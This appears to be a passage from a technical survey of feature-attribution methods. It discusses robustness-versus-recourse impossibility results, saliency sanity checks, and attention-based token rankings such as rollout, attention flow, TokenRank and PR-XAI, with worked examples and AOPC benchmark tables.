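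In *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) instead try to recover the exact order of the most important features. Their method trains many small models on random subsets of the rows and features, averages the ranks, discards the lower half of the features and repeats. They prove that it finds the correct top k with high probability. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the proof assumes that the top k features have no ties and that the more important feature in a pair ranks higher in more than half of their direct comparisons. Interchangeable features violate both assumptions.

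Some scores are uncertain even when the model's structure is fixed. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies decision trees in which each endpoint, or leaf, stores the proportion of its training cases that belong to a class. If a leaf holds 60 cases and 20 belong to the class, its value is ⅓. One more case of unknown class could make it anything from 20/61 to 21/61. Zhu and colleagues calculate the furthest each SHAP value could move if a chosen number of such cases were added, however they were distributed among the leaves. This is manageable because a SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf values. The calculation gives each SHAP value an interval, and features whose intervals overlap can share a tier in a coarser ranking. The method keeps each tree's splits fixed, so the intervals don't cover retraining that changes which feature the trees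 use first.

### Small changes to the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) found that two similar images with the same predicted label could have very different saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) turned this finding into a requirement that similar inputs get similar explanations.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that the requirement can conflict with helping people change a decision. They read the scores as a direction in which to change the input and ask for two properties:

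- **Recourse sensitivity:** if the user can get a satisfactory result by changing the input by no more than a distance δ, the scores point towards an input that achieves it.
- **Robustness:** the scores vary continuously with the input, so they never jump.

Recourse and robustness are each easy to achieve alone. An attribution method that points to the nearest satisfactory input provides recourse, and one that gives every feature a score of zero is perfectly robust. But for almost any definition of a satisfactory result based on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

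Suppose a user wants to raise f(x) = x² by at least 2, can move x by at most 2, and uses the sign of a score to choose the direction. Below x = −0.5, only moving left works, so the score must be negative. Above x = 0.5, only moving right works, so the score must be positive. In between, both directions work, so the score can have either sign, but it can't be zero, because zero gives no direction. A continuous score would have to pass through zero to get from negative to positive, so no continuous score works for every x.

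SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives 2x for this model. It is continuous but gives no direction at x = 0. Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a model that checks whether a profile photo has enough contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected photo, the gradient methods returned a blank map, although darkening the background would have fixed the photo.

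Integrated gradients also fails recourse sensitivity, partly because it wasn't designed to show which way a user should change a feature. For the function x² with a baseline of 0, it gives x a score of 9 at x = −3, which is correct as a measure of how far the output is above the baseline output. But a user who reads the positive score as advice to increase x would lower the output.

The theorem is about scores, and a model with one feature has only one possible ranking. With two features, the ranking can have the same problem. Suppose a bank approves anyone with at least $50,000 in either income or savings, and an applicant can raise one of them by up to $6,000 but not both. Someone with an income of $45,000 and savings of $40,000 should raise their income, so income should rank first. If the figures are swapped, savings should rank first. We can move gradually from one applicant to the other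 through someone with $45,000 of each, and the top-ranked feature must switch along the way. More generally, a total ranking that isn't the same for every input must change abruptly somewhere.

Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting a set of options instead of a single one. For x², the set would contain "left" below −0.5, both directions from −0.5 to 0.5, and "right" above 0.5. The set changes at −0.5 and 0.5, but the sets on either side of each point share an option. The applicant with $45,000 of each would learn that raising either income or savings is enough, which is more useful than an arbitrary choice between them. If a single answer is necessary, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse ahead of robustness.

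Fokkema and colleagues prove that a ranking can be both faithful and stable if the satisfactory inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The nearest satisfactory input is then unique and moves gradually as the user's input changes. If the bank required at least $50,000 each in income and savings, its approval region would be convex, but the either-or rule creates a corner where the nearest route to approval switches between raising income and raising savings.

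### When scores ought to change

A method can always become more stable by ignoring the model. Sengupta and colleagues measure the reliability of an explanation as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the scores after small disturbances such as noise in the input, retraining or a shift in the data. A method that gives every feature the same constant score gets a perfect 1. If Δ is an ordinary distance, dividing all scores by ten can also raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.91 without changing the ranking.

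In tests by Sengupta and colleagues, mutual information scored as more reliable than SHAP and integrated gradients. But mutual information is calculated over a whole dataset, so noise in one input barely changes it. They present their index as a complement to measures of faithfulness, and these examples show why it can't replace those measures.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests for the opposite failure. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or in a cascade through the whole network, and compares the new saliency maps with the originals. The second trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases, the maps should change substantially, because the network has either lost what it learned from the real labels or never learned from them. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that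 guided backpropagation and the related method Guided Grad-CAM failed.

Later work made that verdict less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the task. It built images containing several objects and trained different models to classify different ones, so a good map had to highlight the object its model was trained to classify. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Sarpong and Commey treat the original tests as necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless numbers would pass them.

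The result also depends on how researchers compare the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a method called SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of an image network. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after was about 1.00, so the order of the pixels had hardly changed. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, fell to about 0.5. The rank correlation is more relevant to anyone who uses only the ranking, and it suggests that the ranking barely depended on those layers.

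Researchers have since applied the same idea to the internal features used as nodes in attribution graphs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted such features from trained language models and from models with random weights. Common quality measures gave similar results for both in many settings. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a feature reflects anything the model learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models.

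## Which properties attention-based token rankings violate

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain anything. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) summarise the dispute in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*. Critics pointed out that the weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance and that different weights can produce the same output. Defenders replied that the weights are still of some use. Later methods process the weights further, and we can check what each step gains.

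### Raw attention, rollout, flow and TokenRank

Raw attention usually means the last layer's attention weights for a special classification token, whose final vector determines the predicted label. By that layer, each position holds a mixture of information from several words, so a weight on the position of "good" applies to that mixture rather than to the word "good" alone.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input. **Attention rollout** multiplies the weights along each path from the classification token to a word, then adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the layers' attention tables. Each layer also adds a position's old vector to attention's output, so rollout first replaces each table A with ½A + ½I, where I links every position to itself. **Attention flow** treats each weight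 as the capacity of a pipe, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. It then calculates the most that could flow from a word to the classification token across all paths.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "not good film". In the last layer, the classification token splits its attention equally between the positions of "good" and "film". In the first layer, "good" splits its attention equally between "not" and itself, and "film" attends only to itself. If we ignore the link that rollout adds from each position to itself, the scores are as follows.

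| Method | not | good | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Rollout | ¼ | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| Flow, one word at a time | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1½ |
| Flow, all words together | 0 to ½ | ½ minus the score of "not" | ½ | 1 |

Raw attention doesn't capture the influence of "not" because that influence passes through "good". Abnar and Zuidema calculate the flow for one word at a time, which gives all three words here the same score. If the flow is calculated for all the words at once, "not" and "good" have to share an edge with a capacity of ½.

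TokenRank, the score that Erel and colleagues derive from a random walk over tokens, uses a single attention matrix A instead of tracing paths through the layers. They note that replacing A with ½A + ½I slows the walk but doesn't change the share of time it spends on each token in the long run.

Tracing attention weights back through the layers to the input, as rollout and flow do, can improve the ranking a lot. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, then measured how much its confidence changed when they blanked out each word. In the last layer, raw attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The benefit was much smaller in a sentiment model, where the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

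### A heavily attended word with no effect

Attention moves a *value vector* from one position to another, and a large weight on an empty vector moves nothing. In the two-layer example, suppose the value vectors are single numbers, −8 for "not", 4 for "good" and 0 for "film". Blanks also have a value of 0, and the weights depend only on position. The output is then

¼(−8) + ¼(4) + ½(0) = −1.

Replacing "film" with a blank doesn't change this output, whatever the other words are, so the dummy property requires "film" to score zero. Every method in the table ranks it first or tied for first. Rollout measures exactly how much of each word reaches the output, but not the value that the word contributes. Multiplying its scores by those values gives −2, 1 and 0, which are the Shapley values.

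In a real model, a word whose value vector adds nothing to the output can still affect the output by taking attention away from other words. If deleting "film" moved all of the classification token's attention to "good", the output would fall from −1 to −2. Whether "film" is a dummy therefore depends on how we remove it, as it does for Shapley values.

Rollout and raw attention also violate completeness and linearity for the model's output. Their scores sum to 1 whether the output is −1 or 50. If we reverse the sign of the output, linearity requires the scores to change sign, but the attention weights stay the same. For a sentiment classifier, both methods would give the same explanation for the "positive" score as for the "negative" one.

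In deep models, rollout can also give every output position nearly the same scores. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with a coefficient κ, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of the rollout table. With d tokens, no row can differ from the average row by more than 2κ(d − 1)/d in total. When κ is small, every position's scores are therefore close to the average row, which is proportional to the column sums of the table. In models that predict a person's age from blood chemistry, κ fell with depth. The complete rollout rankings agreed only weakly with approximate SHAP rankings, although some of the top features matched. Biccari and colleagues recommend rollout only for studying how attention spreads, because it omits value vectors, normalisation and the layers between attention steps.

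### A Shapley value of the wrong game

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flow is a Shapley value and argue that raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out are not. In their argument against raw attention, they take completeness to mean that a group's worth is the attention its members give. Each token gives a total of 1, so each would have a Shapley value of 1. But tokens receive different amounts of attention, so the amounts they receive can't all match their Shapley values.

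Their claim that no game has these scores as its Shapley values is too strong, because any scores are the Shapley values of the game in which a group's worth is the sum of its members' scores. Their proof also doesn't account for simple sums such as x₁ + x₂, where leave-one-out equals the Shapley value, though the two differ in the toy model.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's positive result concerns tokens in the same layer. They calculate one maximum flow for the whole graph and define a group's worth as the flow through its members. Because they don't recalculate the flow for each group, removing a token reduces the group's worth by exactly that token's flow, which is therefore its Shapley value. The same construction turns any scores into Shapley values.

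Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in one layer can compete for capacity in later layers. In the two-layer example, "not" and "good" could each send ½ alone, but only ½ together. If we recalculate the flow for each group of words, each word's Shapley value is ¼. But a maximum-flow program may send the full ½ through "not" and nothing through "good", which violates symmetry. Metzger and colleagues avoid this by adding up separate flows for each token, and they admit that the result is a Shapley value only in a trivial sense.

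Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that the original scores aren't well defined, because many flows can reach the same maximum. They add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through a pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity. Only one flow then minimises the total, and in the example that flow gives "not" and "good" equal scores of about ¼. This restores symmetry, but their proof that the scores are Shapley values still defines a group's worth as its share of one fixed flow.

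None of these versions divides up the model's output. In the example, "film" supplies half of the flow but contributes nothing to the output, so it is a dummy in the model but not in the flow game. A score that satisfies the axioms for the flow game is therefore wrong for the model.

For a single output position, the total flow is always 1. It can't exceed 1 because the classification token's weights sum to 1, and it reaches 1 because the rollout amounts themselves form a flow of that size. The total is therefore the same however confident the model is, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write that it reflects the model's confidence.

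### Monotonicity when weights compete

The usual monotonicity axioms add a link and leave the others alone. Attention makes this impossible because the softmax turns raw scores s into weights by the formula

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ).

Suppose a position has attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three tokens. If we raise the third token's raw score s enough to double exp(s), the weights become 0.42, 0.25 and 0.33. The first two weights both shrink by the same factor.

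Restated for this kind of change, monotonicity means that when one position raises its raw score for one token, that token's importance should rise, and no token that scored the same or lower should overtake it. Raw attention satisfies this for the weights it uses. TokenRank with damping does too, because PageRank's guarantee still holds when a single node shifts weight towards a single target.

Rollout satisfies the condition for links in the first layer, where positions still hold single words, but can violate it in higher layers. Suppose that in each of the first two layers, "film" attends only to "good", "good" attends only to "not", and "not" attends only to itself. After two layers, including the links from each position to itself, the position of "film" is ½ "good", ¼ "film" and ¼ "not", while the position of "good" is ¼ "good" and ¾ "not". If the classification token then shifts its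 attention from the position of "film" to the position of "good", the word "good" loses half its rollout score.

This failure is reasonable because the stronger link leads to a position that mostly contains "not". We can expect monotonicity for positions in a given layer, but not for the words that started there. Even for positions, the guarantee applies only to the graph, because changing a weight in one layer of the model also changes the vectors from which later layers calculate their weights.

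### PR-XAI and its two-way links

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) applies PageRank to a graph with one node for each token in each layer. A six-token sentence in a six-layer model gives 42 nodes, counting the input as a layer. Links run between neighbouring layers in both directions, with the same weight each way, and the damping factor is 0.85.

The method has three versions. PR-A uses attention weights averaged over the heads. PR-G uses the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to each weight, and sets negative gradients to zero. PR-AG multiplies each weight by its gradient, then sets negative products to zero.

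The gradient largely solves the problem with "film". The value of "film" is 0, so changing the attention it receives doesn't affect the output, and PR-AG gives its links a weight of zero. PR-AG still strictly violates the dummy property, because "film" gets the credit that every node starts with, but no word can rank below it. Removing negative products creates another problem, because PR-AG then ties "good" with "film" in the two-layer example, even though "good" works against a negative prediction.

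The published formulas are also inconsistent, because the algorithm divides each row of the link table by its sum, while the update formula needs columns that sum to 1. Combining the two as printed would give every node the same score. The experiments probably avoided this error because they used NetworkX, a standard software package.

The two-way links raise a more basic concern, because PageRank can violate monotonicity on undirected graphs. In the mechanism Boldi and colleagues describe, a node with few links that joins one with many passes on a much larger fraction of its own score than it receives of the other node's. This mechanism doesn't need cliques, although the known counterexamples are built from them. Those counterexamples don't carry over directly to a layered graph, which can't contain a clique of three or more nodes because nodes in the same layer never link to each other.

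The same failure occurs even in a layered graph with a single attention layer. The graph has 13 words and 13 positions that read them. Words a and b attend only to themselves. Word c attends equally to ten other words, and those ten attend only to c. One of the ten then moves 10% of its attention from c to a.

| Word | Link weight before | Link weight after | PageRank before | PageRank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
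| a | 1 | 1.1 | 6.67 | 6.42 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| c | 10 | 9.9 | 34.23 | 34.48 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

Word a receives more attention, but its score falls below b's, while word c loses attention and its score rises. Word a now sends an eleventh of its credit to the new reader, which has a lower score and sends back only a tenth of its own.

So PR-XAI's graph can violate both score monotonicity and rank monotonicity. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but replacing the zeros in this example with tiny positive weights would barely change the scores. PR-AG's weights don't have to sum to 1, so one link can grow without weakening others. If we add the new link and leave the others unchanged, a's score falls further, to 6.39. The example is artificial, and Azarkhalili and colleagues don't test how often such reversals happen in trained models with many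 layers.

The example also shows that PR-XAI's order can differ from the order of summed link weight, since node a has more weight than node b but ranks lower. Without damping, the two orders would always agree, because each link has the same weight in both directions. Damping can make them differ because it gives every node the same starting credit, regardless of its link weight.

PR-XAI's appendix bounds how far a change in starting credit can move the scores. It follows that the total gap between the nodes' PageRank scores and their shares of the link weight is at most the total gap between those shares and equal shares. So if all nodes have about the same link weight, their PageRank scores must be similar. This may explain why PR-A gave nearly uniform scores to "it is not too fast and not too slow", while PR-AG picked out both occurrences of "not". Azarkhalili and colleagues don't compare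 PR-AG with a simple sum of its own link weights, so their results don't show how much PageRank adds.

### Models that read from left to right

Azarkhalili and colleagues apply PR-XAI only to encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, and not to left-to-right decoder models such as GPT. They explain that information in a decoder moves only forward, so later tokens would receive too much importance.

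That would be true of a one-way walk, but their algorithm links neighbouring layers in both directions, so the walker can go back. A bias towards early tokens is more likely. If four tokens each spread their attention evenly over themselves and all earlier tokens, position alone gives the first a total of 2.08, the second 1.08, the third 0.58 and the last 0.25.

TokenRank has a more extreme version of this problem. The first token in a decoder can attend only to itself, so a random walk that reaches it can never leave. Every other token gives the first one at least a little weight, so without damping every walk eventually ends there. The first token then gets a score of 1 and all the others get 0, regardless of the text.

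Abnar and Zuidema warn of the same bias in rollout and flow, and suggest correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues make this precise with a property they call *positional independence*, which requires every token to get the same score when all attention weights are equal. They achieve this by dividing each token's flow by a number that depends on its position. The correction is exact for equal weights, but it may not remove the effect of position when the weights differ.

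### What happens when the top tokens disappear

To compare rankings, Azarkhalili and colleagues mask the top k% of tokens and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. For N texts, with ŷᵢ the label originally predicted for text xᵢ, they calculate

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | xᵢ with its top k% masked)].

AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", is averaged over k = 10, 20, …, 90. A higher value means that the top-ranked tokens mattered more to the prediction. The table shows results for BERT on SST2, a set of short film reviews, and on Yelp reviews.

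| Method | SST2 | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| AGF (attention flow with PR-AG's link weights) | 0.427 | 0.429 |
| PR-AG | 0.412 | 0.437 |
| AttCAT (attention, gradients and token features) | 0.405 | 0.431 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| PR-A | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| PartialLRP (a form of relevance propagation) | 0.371 | 0.443 |
| Attention flow | 0.371 | 0.398 |
| LIME | 0.362 | 0.361 |
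| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.383 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.260 |

The figures for AGF and attention flow come from Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's earlier paper. The later paper omits both methods, although the 11 baselines the two papers share have identical scores. With the omitted methods included, AGF beats PR-AG on SST2, and its lead is much larger on IMDB's longer film reviews, at 0.498 to 0.380.

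PartialLRP leads on Yelp. Azarkhalili and colleagues suggest this is because Yelp reviews often mix praise with complaints and use strong qualifiers, but they don't test this explanation. The best-performing method also depends on the model. With DistilBERT instead of BERT, AttCAT leads on both datasets.

Satisfying more axioms doesn't reliably produce a higher AOPC. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and the dummy property, but PR-AG and AttCAT score higher on both datasets. Completeness can't directly raise a method's AOPC, because AOPC uses only the order of the tokens. PR-AG also scores well even though its graph allows violations of monotonicity.

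Rankings do seem to be worse when they ignore a token's effect on the output. Switching from PR-A to PR-AG keeps the graph and the ranking algorithm but gives zero weight to links that have no effect on the prediction. This raises AOPC from 0.372 to 0.412 on SST2 and from 0.394 to 0.437 on Yelp. The same change to attention flow raises it from 0.371 to 0.427 on SST2 and from 0.398 to 0.429 on Yelp. These comparisons are the best evidence here that violating the dummy property leads to worse rankings, though the gradients also add information about which label the model predicted.

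Azarkhalili and colleagues came closer to testing the dummy property directly. They surrounded film reviews with neutral sentences and measured how well each method's top 10% of tokens stayed within the original review. With 50 to 100 extra tokens on each side, PR-AG scored 0.78 out of 1, KernelSHAP 0.73, and AttCAT and raw attention 0.67 each.

Erel and colleagues tested TokenRank on image models by removing the attention paid to the highest-ranked image patches first. They measured the average accuracy that remained, so lower is better. TokenRank scored 0.26 on standard vision transformers, barely better than simple column sums at 0.27. Its largest advantage was on the DINOv2 family of models, where it scored 0.64 against 0.71. Taking indirect links into account therefore helped, but usually only a little.

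Masking results can depend heavily on the details of the test. On IMDB, Azarkhalili and colleagues found an AOPC of 0.350 for integrated gradients' top tokens and 0.026 for its bottom ones, the reverse of the pattern that You and colleagues found on long reviews. Even on the same data, a different measure can change which method does best. KernelSHAP did best on SST2 when Azarkhalili and colleagues measured how far masking reduced the classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy. Masking its top tokens left an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.56 for integrated gradients, 0.57 for PR-AG and 0.81 for rollout.
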